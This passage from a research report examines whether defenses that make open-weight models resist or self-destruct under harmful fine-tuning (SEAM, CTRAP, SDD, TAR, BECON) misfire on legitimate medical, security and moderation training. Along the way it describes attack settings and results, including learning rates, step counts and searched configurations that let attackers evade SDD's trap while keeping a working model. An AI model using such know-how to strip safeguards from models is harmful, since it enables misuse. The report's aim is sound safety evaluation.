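Whether a defense appears to hurt or help benign fine-tuning can depend on the choice of baseline. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with BECON, an anchoring defense that shapes the loss on harmful data around the released weights so that training on that data progresses slowly.

When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the BECON version of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, it scored 16.0 per cent, compared with 18.2 for the original model. In a separate experiment that imitated a hosted fine-tuning service, the BECON version again scored 16.0 after training on clean GSM8K data, but the baseline scored only 12.2. That baseline had first gone through ordinary safety training, which apparently made it worse at learning mathematics. Whether BECON lowers or raises the user's score therefore depends on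 the baseline.

Both comparisons are legitimate. A developer who would do the safety training anyway wants to know how much further the defense lowers performance, while a hospital choosing between a defended model and an ordinary one wants to know the total difference. CTRAP's baseline is a safety-trained model. With Llama-2-7B, it scored 10.9 on GSM8K, well below the score of about 18 that the original model reached in the SEAM and BECON tests. Because the set-ups differ, the gap doesn't measure how much the safety training lowered the score, but it is a reason not to treat CTRAP's equal averages as proof that users lose nothing compared with the original model.

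On the other two tasks, BECON compared well with the original model. Its accuracy was 93.5 per cent on SST2, compared with 93.9 for the original, and 88.5 per cent on AGNEWS, compared with 84.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and Nguyen and colleagues concede, based on the GSM8K result, that the defense does not fully preserve trainability. Because BECON is an anchoring defense, its results also do not show how often a self-destruction defense would misfire.

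### General ability after harmless training

Most of these tests scored the model only on the task it had just learned, which would not reveal a loss of other abilities.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SDD-defended models on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and then tested them on MMLU and OpenBookQA. The SDD version of Llama-2-7B-chat improved from 47.0 to 49.1 per cent on MMLU and from 33.0 to 35.0 per cent on OpenBookQA. The SDD version of plain Llama-2-7B, which had no earlier chat training, barely changed on MMLU (45.8 to 45.9) and gained slightly on OpenBookQA (31.8 to 32.6).

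Fine-tuning on ShareGPT clearly did not trigger the degradation. But the results include no undefended model trained on ShareGPT, and such a model might have gained more. Chen and colleagues also don't report whether the SDD models became better at conversation, which is the usual reason to train on ShareGPT. Their claim of "no adverse effects" is therefore based on one general-purpose dataset and two tests of knowledge, which the dataset was not meant to improve.

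The TAR result is similar. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics data, and its score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, which shows that the model can still learn. Ruling out a false positive would also require knowing how much the undefended model gains from the same data. Economics is also an easy test for a defense aimed at hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on immunology or drug chemistry would be much more informative.

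For CTRAP, Yi and colleagues tracked the collapse loss on held-out text during benign fine-tuning, and it stayed level. This is consistent with the trap not being triggered, though it is unclear exactly what quantity their plots show.

### Data that come closer to harm

The SEAM paper includes the most demanding tests of content. One uses OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which researchers use to detect models that refuse too readily. Wang and colleagues paired 2,000 of these prompts with answers from GPT-5-mini and used LoRA to train the SEAM and undefended versions of Llama-2-7B on them for three passes. The SEAM model's general ability rose from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent and the undefended model's from 51.6 to 52.6, so the gap between them shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2.

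The training also had the effect a user would want. On XSTest, a separate test of refusals, the SEAM model wrongly refused 16 per cent of safe requests before the training and 8 per cent afterwards. After the training, it still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests. The undefended model ended up worse on both counts, refusing 14 per cent of safe requests and 90 per cent of unsafe ones.

This suggests that alarming vocabulary alone does not trigger SEAM, and it fits the idea that the trap responds to compliance with malicious requests rather than to dangerous subjects. However, LoRA weakens the trap even when all the data are harmful, so the OR-Bench run may have been safe because of its data or because LoRA would have kept most runs safe. Full-parameter training on the same 2,000 prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

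Wang and colleagues' attacks with mixed data, in which zero to 20 per cent of the examples were harmful, also test how SEAM affects users whose data are partly harmful. After these attacks, the SEAM model scored between 50.7 and 52.6 per cent on general ability, and the undefended model scored between 51.2 and 53.2. The SEAM model was never more than 1.2 points behind at any harmful share. Its scores showed no steady trend as that share grew, although Wang and colleagues describe a gradual decline. It scored 51.5 with no harmful data, peaked at 52.6 with 5 per cent and scored 50.8 with 20 per cent.

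The ordinary examples in these mixtures came from Alpaca, the same dataset that defines SEAM's benign gradient. This favoured SEAM in the test, because the ordinary data pushed the weights almost exactly in the direction that SEAM treats as benign. Legitimate users would have different ordinary data, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a security team's code.

The simplified formula from the discussion of gradient overlap gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a harmful share of 0.2 and an assumed cosine of −0.8, the rest of the data must contribute more than 0.16 in the benign direction to keep the result positive. Alpaca contributes 0.8, so ordinary data only a quarter as well aligned with the benign direction would contribute 0.2, which is still enough. If the illustration is roughly right, the result for mixtures should hold with a different dataset, though it would need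 testing before anyone relied on it.

A model can also keep its general ability after training on the mixtures and still fail a legitimate user. After training with 20 per cent harmful data, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 76.6 per cent on malicious prompts, while the SEAM model's was 9.5 per cent. The SEAM model kept its general ability but had learned little from the harmful fifth of the data. That is ideal for a developer worried about attackers, but a legitimate user might need the model to learn exactly that fifth, because it contains the malware samples or the toxic messages. The user would then get a capable model that had not learned the task. This is also a false positive under the definition used here, and a test that reports only general ability would miss it.

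### Learning rate and length of training

SEAM tested mixtures of harmful and benign data at a learning rate of 0.00005, half the rate at which purely harmful data reduced the model to guessing. It tested no mixture at 0.0001 or above, so its finding that 20 per cent harmful data is safe applies only below that rate. A low rate is not enough to protect the model either, because a long enough run on harmful data also destroys it. To claim that mixed data are harmless, a developer would have to vary both the learning rate and the length of the run.

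Wang and colleagues don't state a learning rate for the four standard tasks, but say they followed the set-up of the paper that introduced Vaccine. Yi and colleagues cite the same paper for their learning rate of 0.00001. SEAM's benign tests may well have used that rate too, which would be a tenth of the rate at which SEAM collapses.

The learning rate in CTRAP's benign tests was certainly 0.00001. Yi and colleagues trained with LoRA for 20 passes through 500 examples, or about 1,000 steps. The test was fair in one respect, because they used the same settings for harmful training. After training on 500 harmful examples, the undefended Gemma-2-9B model gave harmful responses 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for the CTRAP model. The defense therefore had an effect at this training intensity, and the benign data still did no clear damage.

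The benign tests used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low for LoRA. Yi and colleagues also used LoRA to build the defense, but at a rate of 0.0005, fifty times higher. Nguyen and colleagues used the same two rates for BECON. A user who fine-tuned at 0.0005 would be far outside the range these benign tests cover.

The effect of a higher learning rate probably depends on the type of defense. BECON held harmful responses to 1 per cent when the attacker used a learning rate of 0.00001, but they rose to 34 per cent at 0.00005 and 48 per cent at 0.0001. An anchoring defense like this weakens as the rate rises, so a legitimate user whose model learns slowly can reasonably try a higher one. With a self-destruction defense, raising the rate could trigger the degradation.

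The mistake would also be hard to undo. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a SEAM model that had collapsed to 24.5 per cent on general ability, using 10,000 examples and 50 passes through the data. Training on benign data brought it to 25.5 per cent, and training on an even mixture of benign and harmful data brought it to 25.8 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original model. They present this as a strength, since an attacker cannot repair the model either. A legitimate user would have to start again from the released weights, and could not tell from the collapsed model which setting was at fault.

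### Ability lost before anyone fine-tunes

Some of the performance loss is present before a user does any further training. SEAM lowers Llama-2-7B's general ability only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, but most of the newer models that Wang and colleagues defended lost more.

| Model | Undefended (%) | SEAM before fine-tuning (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 50.8 | 0.8 |
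| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 6.3 |

All of SEAM's benign fine-tuning tests used Llama-2-7B, which is tied for the smallest loss in the table. The SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B starts 6.3 points behind the original model. Unless fine-tuning closes that gap, every run on the SEAM version would count as a false positive at a two-point margin, even if the degradation was never triggered.

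BECON's average over four general tests fell by only 1.3 points, partly because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 3.6. BECON lost 4.6 points on ARC, a science test, and 3.7 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) independently measured this initial loss of ability in *TAMPERBENCH*, a public toolkit for attacking open-weight models and testing them afterwards. They tested general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before any attack, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the gap comes from formatting, since the TAR model failed to give the letter of its answer 22 per cent of the time. When a second language model judged the answers by their content, the TAR model's score rose to 24 per cent,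 still far below the undefended model's. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that TAR's developers had released, so a faulty copy of the method cannot explain the result.

On the Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters, their own implementation of CTRL, an anchoring defense that rewrites the training examples, cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 40 per cent to about 8. But when they trained the model on the same mix of data without CTRL's rewriting, it failed in the same way. The damage therefore seems to come from the data or the training settings in their implementation, rather than from CTRL's central idea.

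T-Vaccine, a relative of Vaccine that protects selected layers of the model, fell to a similar level in their tests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that its developers may not have designed it to work well before fine-tuning, because they evaluated it only afterward. This is a good reason to test a defended model both before and after fine-tuning.

Better settings can reduce how much capability a model loses when a defense is first applied. Hossain and colleagues searched for such settings for two anchoring defenses, Booster and a version of TAR. The drop in MMLU-Pro score from Booster shrank from 14 points to 8 on one model, and the drop from TAR shrank from 13 to 7 on another. A poor result for a defense may therefore reflect hastily chosen settings as much as the method.

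### Whether the trap works at all

A defense that never triggers will pass every benign test, so good results on harmless data mean little unless the same defended model also degrades under harmful training.

Hossain and colleagues built their own SDD versions of three newer models, using the settings from the original paper, and attacked each with several kinds of harmful fine-tuning. For each attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD models became almost as harmful as the undefended ones, so an attacker could avoid the trap and keep a working model. Similarly, Zloczower and colleagues' CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B kept most of its ability through harmful training.

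These failures may come from moving the defense to a new model without retuning it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same Llama-2 models that were unharmed by fine-tuning on ShareGPT lost much of their ability under malicious training, so the benign result applies to models in which the defense can trigger. A developer who moves SDD to a newer model would have to repeat both the benign and the malicious tests.

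Hossain and colleagues also include benign fine-tuning in their benchmark, but their main results cannot reveal false positives. They wanted to know whether harmless training weakens a model's safeguards, and they applied the same limit on lost ability when choosing which run to report. That limit would have excluded any benign run that triggered the degradation and ruined the model. To look for false positives with the toolkit, a researcher would instead have to report the benign run that most reduces general ability.

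## Adapting a defended model to medicine

A medical team can adapt a general model in two stages. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next word in raw text, such as journal articles or hospital notes. Instruction tuning then trains it on questions paired with good answers. Either stage could trigger a defense, and the team might not find out until it evaluates the finished model.

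### How medical teams train

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) is a well-documented recent example. The team skipped continued pretraining and started with six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, fine-tuning each on 533,888 medical questions and answers. About 196,000 of the questions came from public datasets of exam questions and patients' queries. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b generated the rest, partly from 14,192 clinical guidelines, and wrote the answers to all the questions. The team made one or two passes through the data at learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001. The published settings list no LoRA rank, so the training probably changed all the weights.

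Other projects use less data and higher learning rates. *AMNESIA* (2026) tests ways of removing medical information from models after first training them on it. Llama 3 8B was trained on 8,820 patient notes, then on the notes plus about 52,900 questions and answers, with a learning rate of 0.00002 in both stages. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes continued pretraining of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, in two passes over a medical text collection.

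LoRA makes the work affordable for small teams. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) reports using it to train a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 168,574 medical exam questions with written explanations. The training needed only one consumer graphics card and produced a 40-megabyte file. LoRA runs often use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) describes training Med42-8B, an existing medical model, to spot biased wording in clinical notes. On notes from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, the best learning rates were 0.0001 and 0.00005, depending on the input format.

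### How these settings compare with the defenses' tests

| Run | Data | Training type | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeditronFO, Apertus-70B | 533,888 medical questions, one pass | Probably full-parameter | 0.00001 |
| MeditronFO, Gemma-3-27B | The same, two passes | Probably full-parameter | 0.000001 |
| *AMNESIA*, Llama 3 8B | Patient notes, then notes and questions | Not LoRA, as far as the settings show | 0.00002 |
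| Med42-8B | MIMIC-IV notes, up to ten passes | LoRA | 0.00005 to 0.0001 |
| TAR, simulated attacks | Biology text, 64 steps | Full-parameter | 0.00002 and 0.00004 |
| TAR, benign test | Economics text, 800 steps | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.000002 |
| CTRAP, benign tests | 500 examples, 20 passes | LoRA | 0.00001 |
| SEAM, main attacks | 1,000 harmful examples, 250 steps | Full-parameter | 0.00002 to 0.0002 |

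The closest match in the table is the patient-notes project, which used a Llama 3 model of the same size as the one Tamirisa and colleagues defended with TAR. It trained at the lower of the two learning rates in TAR's simulated attacks, which is ten times the rate in TAR's benign test. If a clinic fine-tuned a TAR model this way, its settings would resemble an attacker's, and only its data could distinguish the two.

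The MeditronFO learning rates are no higher than the one in CTRAP's benign tests, but the runs are much longer. The Apertus-70B run used 64 sequences per step, with several examples packed into each sequence. Assuming an average of eight examples per sequence, the run took about 1,040 steps, and the product of learning rate and steps is about 0.010. The learning rate declined during training, so the effective product is nearer 0.005. In Wang and colleagues' attacks, products of 0.005 to 0.0125 lowered SEAM models' general ability by about 3 to 12 points. A large medical run at a low rate could therefore move the weights far enough to do partial damage, if its data pushed them in the harmful direction.

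The evidence has a bigger gap on continued pretraining. The tests of benign fine-tuning for SEAM, CTRAP and SDD used classification tasks, exam questions, instructions and conversations. Only TAR's economics test used ordinary text, taken from textbooks. No developer of a self-destruction defense has reported the effect of training the defended model on thousands of pages of hospital notes.

### Where medical data resemble proxy harmful data

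Developers have used two kinds of proxy harmful data. SEAM's examples show harmful behavior, in which someone makes a malicious request and the model complies. TAR's biosecurity examples cover a field of knowledge, regardless of who is asking or why.

TAR's definition of that field was very broad. Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to sort biology passages from a public text collection into cellular biology and everything else. They put the 7,558 cellular-biology passages into the proxy harmful data, together with 54,258 samples from a general biology dataset, and treated the other 42,426 passages as harmless. Much of oncology, immunology and pathology is cellular biology, so a cancer centre's training text could closely resemble what this defense treats as harmful. For chemistry, they used a private dataset, so a toxicology team could not check its own data against it.

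The table below gives invented examples from the fields where overlap seems most likely. They match by subject, and nobody has measured how similar their gradients are.

| Field | What a medical team might train on | Proxy data it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | How mutations affect a virus's spread or drug resistance | Biosecurity text |
| Toxicology | How a nerve agent or pesticide stops breathing, and how to treat it | Hazardous-chemistry text |
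| Overdose | The amount of a painkiller that damages the liver | Questions about self-harm and drugs |
| Self-harm | A patient's message about suicide, with a crisis worker's reply | Questions about self-harm |
| Sexual health | Frank advice about sexual practices and infection | Sexually explicit content |
| Controlled drugs | Converting a morphine dose to another opioid | Questions about drug abuse and banned substances |

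The last four rows correspond to categories in BeaverTails, the source of SEAM's harmful examples. SEAM's tests suggest that the defense responds more to compliance with malicious requests than to vocabulary. If so, fine-tuning on these topics may be less likely to trigger it than the overlap implies. A pharmacology textbook contains no such requests. Harm-reduction conversations resemble them more closely, because someone asks how to take an illegal drug with less risk and the service answers directly.

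A crisis line has the reverse problem. The caller's question may look just like one in the proxy data, but the reply doesn't comply with it. Fine-tuning on these exchanges probably wouldn't degrade a model defended with SEAM. It might degrade one defended with SDD, since training on any new kind of answer to such questions, even a crisis worker's, could trigger the degradation.

Specialist teams are also more likely than general ones to trigger the degradation. SEAM tolerated a modest share of harmful data at a moderate learning rate, so the few pages on poisoning in a general hospital's corpus are unlikely to matter much, whereas a poison-control centre's corpus is mostly about poisoning.

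### Biology lost along with hazardous knowledge

A biosecurity safeguard can remove useful biology knowledge from a model before a medical team fine-tunes it. The TAR paper reports a 12.6-point drop in MMLU accuracy, but that figure excludes subjects related to biosecurity. The paper doesn't report the loss in adjacent biology, which a hospital would most want to know.

The initial safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal response to the proxy harmful data, accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost, and the tamper-resistance training accounted for the other 5.0. A developer can recover some of the lost points by accepting a weaker defense. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave tamper resistance a quarter of the weight, the score outside biology was 62.5 per cent, but average accuracy on biosecurity questions after the attacks rose from 35.2 to 39.9 per cent.

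*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports the missing kind of measurement, though for a different method. The paper introduced the biosecurity questions that TAR's developers used, along with an unlearning method called CUT, which pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text toward that of a novice. The researchers used CUT to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two models, then tested the models on neighbouring subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

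| Test | Zephyr-7B before → after (%) | Yi-34B before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models lost essentially all the virology knowledge the test could detect. The researchers acknowledge that CUT removed introductory virology, which any infectious-disease doctor needs. The models retained much more of their college biology. Zephyr's score there fell by the equivalent of one question out of 144, though Yi's fell by more than six points.

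Part of the problem was the choice of data. The researchers used papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, to represent hazardous biology, and Wikipedia articles to represent harmless text. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but didn't use them because they found that CUT worked better when the harmless text was very different from the text it was removing. As a result, nothing in the training protected ordinary virology.

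Narrower proxy data might avoid some of this. The same paper suggests that a developer could remove the history of bioweapons programs without much effect on research into countermeasures. Its researchers did not try to make models unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Their account of chemical weapons shows the difficulty, since it includes how the weapons damage health, which emergency doctors need to know to treat victims.

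After ordinary unlearning, a medical team can probably recover the lost knowledge. In the WMDP paper, a model unlearned with CUT regained its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions after fine-tuning on cybersecurity text, and virology knowledge would presumably return the same way. Tamper resistance is meant to prevent this recovery. In one attack on a TAR model, 1,000 steps of training on biosecurity text never brought the loss below 7, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100. An infectious-disease team training on similar text might get no further, though it would notice the problem because the training loss would stop falling.

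Filtering the original training data creates a similar obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data with dual-use biology text filtered out resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore that knowledge. The paper reports no loss of general ability, but a virologist would need to know how much knowledge of virology the model lost. Neither filtering nor TAR is a self-destruction defense. If a developer built one with proxy data as broad as TAR's, a team trying to restore missing virology knowledge could lose the model's other abilities too.

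### When medicine is the target

So far, the defense has hindered the medical team only by accident, but a future defense could do so deliberately. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024), which sets out what a defense against harmful fine-tuning should achieve, suggests that future work could extend such defenses to fields that are "not explicitly harmful but nonetheless are high risk", including health, law, finance and military uses.

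There is a case for restricting medical fine-tuning, because a badly trained medical chatbot can hurt people even if its maker means well. But a restriction in the weights would affect a careless start-up and a hospital with a clinical trial in the same way. It would also block the specialised training that Thinking Machines Lab tells users to do before they use its model in medicine. Like an auditor's, a hospital's failed training run would be a false positive even though the defense had worked as designed.

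The paper acknowledges some of the drawbacks for legitimate fine-tuning. It treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can usefully fine-tune is still protected from attackers, but it warns that losing trainability would create strong social pressure to undo the defense for harmless reasons. Medical teams would be an obvious source of that pressure.

### Why partial damage is worse than collapse

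If a hospital's training triggers CTRAP as its designers intended and the model answers every question with "error", the hospital loses the training run and discards the model. But the model might instead still write fluent, well-organised answers while becoming slightly worse at adjusting doses for patients with kidney disease, or at recognising a rare metabolic disorder. It might then pass its evaluation, and doctors might use it.

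The published attacks on SEAM and CTRAP show that self-destruction defenses can destroy only some of a model's general ability. These attacks used harmful data and general tests, so they don't show that medical training would cause dosing errors. But medical fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, on data that only partly overlaps with the proxy data, seems more likely to cause partial damage than complete collapse.

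A large loss in one subject can also be hard to notice from conversation or an average score. After CUT, Zephyr's virology score fell by almost 30 points, but its MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points and its conversation score fell only from 7.33 to 7.20 out of 10.

Medical training has side effects that could hide the damage from a tamper-triggered defense. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used no such defense, yet the average of three general tests fell for four of their six models. For Apertus-70B, it dropped from 53.6 to 42.7 per cent, mostly because the model became much worse at following precise instructions, while its average on four medical exams rose by 5.3 points. A team that saw this pattern in a defended model could easily attribute it to ordinary specialisation, and without a matched run it would have no good way to tell whether the defense had contributed.

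### Clinical checks that could catch it

A standard medical exam is too broad to show whether the defense has damaged a narrow skill such as dosing. MedQA, one of the tests that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used, has 1,273 questions. If 50 of them concerned dosing and the defense caused the model to get ten more of those wrong, the total score would fall by only 0.8 points. That is within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points either way for a model that scores about 70 per cent. The team would need a separate test with several hundred dosing questions, covering children, kidney and liver disease, drug interactions and conversions between units. A pharmacist should set the correct dose ranges in advance. Rare diagnoses also need their own set of cases, scored separately from common ones.

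A team should also score each subject in the overlap table separately. For biology, it could use part of BioTIER, a set of 542 specialist-written prompts described in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The set includes 144 harmless prompts that come close to dangerous topics and that a model should always answer. A defended model that refuses them or gets them wrong has probably lost biology knowledge that a doctor or researcher could need. The team should run these checks both before and after its own training.

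Open-ended tests can show problems that multiple-choice questions miss. HealthBench, which Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also used, grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. But longer answers can raise the score, so a model could lose some accuracy and still gain points by writing more. Apertus-70B gained 10.0 points after medical training, but only 4.6 once the researchers adjusted for its longer answers.

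Having clinicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them would be a stronger check, though not for everything. In the comparisons that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew on, clinicians agreed only modestly about which of two answers was safer, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is another reason to test doses against fixed answers instead of asking clinicians for an overall impression. A team also cannot rely on another language model to judge the answers. A clinician who checked 60 of the project's training examples found six factual errors and four fabrications, of which two AI judges found only three and one, respectively.

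### The missing experiment

The papers that introduced SEAM, CTRAP and SDD don't include a test of a full medical adaptation. The closest result is Wang and colleagues' run on medical exam questions, which provides little evidence about patient notes, large corpora or specialties that overlap with the proxy data.

The missing experiment would give defended and undefended copies of the same model identical continued pretraining on clinical notes and instruction tuning on medical questions. It would test both LoRA and full-parameter training, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and vary the share of text on subjects such as virology, overdose and self-harm from none to all. Researchers would then compare the two copies on dosing, rare diagnoses, adjacent biology and general ability, and count a false positive wherever the defended copy did worse by more than a margin set in advance.

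## Training on harmful material for security and content moderation

Security teams and content moderators deliberately collect malware, phishing messages and abuse because their models have to recognise them, whereas medical data overlap with a developer's proxy harmful data by accident. The chance that training on security or moderation data triggers a defense probably depends on whether it teaches the model to write labels, explanations or the harmful material itself.

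### What security models learn

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, a defensive security model, by continuing to pretrain the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, 2025). Cisco repeated high-quality material on attackers' tactics and techniques in the training data. Security teams are piloting or using the model to summarise alerts, rank vulnerabilities by urgency and suggest how an attacker might move through a network.

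In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a later version to reason step by step. They made three passes over about two million synthetic examples, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Just over a quarter of the examples were about security, and the rest covered mathematics, coding, science, safety and general conversation.

This is far more training than any published test of a self-destruction defense has used. Even with 1,000 examples per step, the run would take 6,000 steps, and the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps would be 0.12. In the attacks by Wang and colleagues, training on purely harmful data reduced a SEAM model to chance-level accuracy when that product was only 0.025. Low training intensity would therefore not protect a project like Cisco's. The project would depend on its data not pushing the weights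 in the harmful direction.

Most of its data probably wouldn't trigger the degradation. The security examples include questions about known vulnerabilities and the weaknesses behind them, and the general examples would help keep the overall direction of training benign. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) introduces *CyberPal 2.0*, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that learn similar tasks, such as matching bug tickets to types of weakness. None of these tasks involve complying with a request for help with a crime.

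Other security datasets are much more like what an attacker would use. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 instruction-response pairs, of which 35 per cent concern malware and 25 per cent social engineering and phishing. They intentionally included harmful code and methods of evading detection alongside educational material. Fine-tuning on the dataset made all seven models they tested less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

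Some defensive projects also teach models to write working attacks. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes training an open-weight model, OpenAegis, to patch vulnerabilities, answer security questions and write proofs of concept, which are small programs that show a vulnerability is real. Defenders also use these programs to check that a patch works, but an attacker could build an exploit from one.

The table gives the risk that each task would trigger a defense like SEAM, which seems to respond to compliance with malicious requests. The ratings are inferences from how SEAM works, and nobody has measured the risks.

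| Security task | What the model learns to write | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising alerts and threat reports | A description of an attack | Low |
| Vulnerability triage | A type of weakness or a priority | Low |
| Patching | Repaired code | Low |
| Malware analysis | An explanation of what malicious code does | Uncertain |
| Phishing simulation | A convincing fraudulent message | High |
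| Proofs of concept | Working attack code | High |

The ratings would change if a defense's proxy harmful data covered cybersecurity as a field of knowledge, as TAR's covered biology. Training on threat reports and malware analysis would then be risky too, and continued pretraining on attackers' techniques might be the riskiest.

After the supervised stage, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated five answers to each question and a program marked each one right or wrong. On harmful questions, TokenBuncher would tend to make the five answers nearly identical, leaving the model little to learn from. This shouldn't affect questions about which weakness caused a vulnerability, but it could block training to write proofs of concept.

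A security team would also need a matched run to interpret a small loss of ability. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 59.3 per cent on MMLU, compared with 61.7 for the Llama model it came from, even though no defense was involved.

### What a moderation classifier learns

A moderation classifier reads a message, or a question and its answer, and labels it as safe or unsafe. Developers often build one by fine-tuning a general language model. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 54,897 examples across eleven harmful topics. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) used more than 1.19 million examples to train models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

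An attacker could train on the same harmful text, but would be minimizing a different loss:

harmful fine-tuning: −log p(harmful answer | question)

moderation: −log p("unsafe" | question, harmful answer)

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to produce harmful answers, while moderation training gives it those answers as input and trains it to produce only the label. The two gradients can still overlap, because both depend on how the model processes the same text and both change many of the same weights. Knowing the text and the purpose of the training is not enough to predict the overlap, so it has to be measured on the defended model.

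The effect of this training could depend heavily on which tokens the training program counts toward the loss. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a classifier made from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, counts only the verdict and the marker that ends the output. Yin and colleagues likewise computed the loss only on their model's output. But a training program can also include the input. If the input contained a 200-token harmful answer and the label were one token, almost all of the loss would come from predicting the harmful answer, and the moderation team would unknowingly be running something close to an attack. This might do little damage to an ordinary model's general ability, but it could ruin the training run on a self-destruction model. A team using a defended model should check this setting first.

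Moderation training can also be light. The BingoGuard run made two passes over its data with 128 examples per step, which took about 860 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000002, the product of learning rate and steps was about 0.0017. The weakest of the main SEAM attacks had a product of 0.005, about three times as large, and lowered the model's general ability by about three points. Even if the gradients overlapped completely, the damage from moderation training would probably be partial.

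A defense could hinder a classifier even without being triggered. RepNoise, for example, scrambles the model's internal response to harmful text, which may remove the information a classifier needs to recognise such text. SEAM seems less likely to have this effect, since the SEAM model still refused nearly all the unsafe requests in XSTest, so it must have been able to recognise them.

Many moderation teams could avoid the problem by using a model without changing its weights. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear classifiers on the internal states of eight chat models, using 432 harmful requests and 432 harmless ones. The classifiers separated new harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. This method cannot trigger a self-destruction defense because it doesn't update the model.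 However, Cao and colleagues used blatant requests for harm and everyday questions, which are much easier to tell apart than the borderline cases that moderators see, and they did not test models with such a defense.

A team could also fine-tune a smaller model. A developer has little reason to put a self-destruction defense in a model of 0.6 billion parameters, because such a model would be of limited use to an attacker. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, which is that size, scored 88.1 on English prompts, compared with 90.0 for the largest, on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, a type of model that analyses text but doesn't write it. For security teams, *SecureBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers an encoder that can detect vulnerabilities in code.

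### The BeaverTails example

Attackers, developers and moderators can all use the BeaverTails dataset. It contains questions, such as how to steal from an employer's cash register, with answers and safety labels. Wang and colleagues took both SEAM's proxy harmful data and their attack examples from BeaverTails, and they scored the attacked model's responses with a harm classifier trained on it.

A moderation team would want to build a tool like this classifier. If it started from a SEAM model, the team would be training on the dataset that the defense uses to represent harm, which might or might not trigger the defense. Wang and colleagues' benign tests don't show whether it would. Two of them, SST2 and AGNEWS, show that a SEAM model can learn to label text, but the texts are film reviews and news stories.

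A direct test would use one set of BeaverTails questions and answers in three runs on the same SEAM model:

1. The model learns to write the harmful answer, as in an attack.
2. The model reads the question and answer and learns only the label.
3. The model reads the same text, but the loss covers the text as well as the label.

At the start of each run, the researchers would measure the cosine similarity between the run's gradient and each of SEAM's harmful and benign gradients. They would then train all runs with equal intensity, test general ability and repeat each run on the undefended model. If only the second run left the SEAM model intact, moderators could fine-tune it safely as long as they restricted the loss to the label. If the second run also damaged the model, the presence of harmful text would be triggering the defense, and moderators would have to avoid fine-tuning the model.

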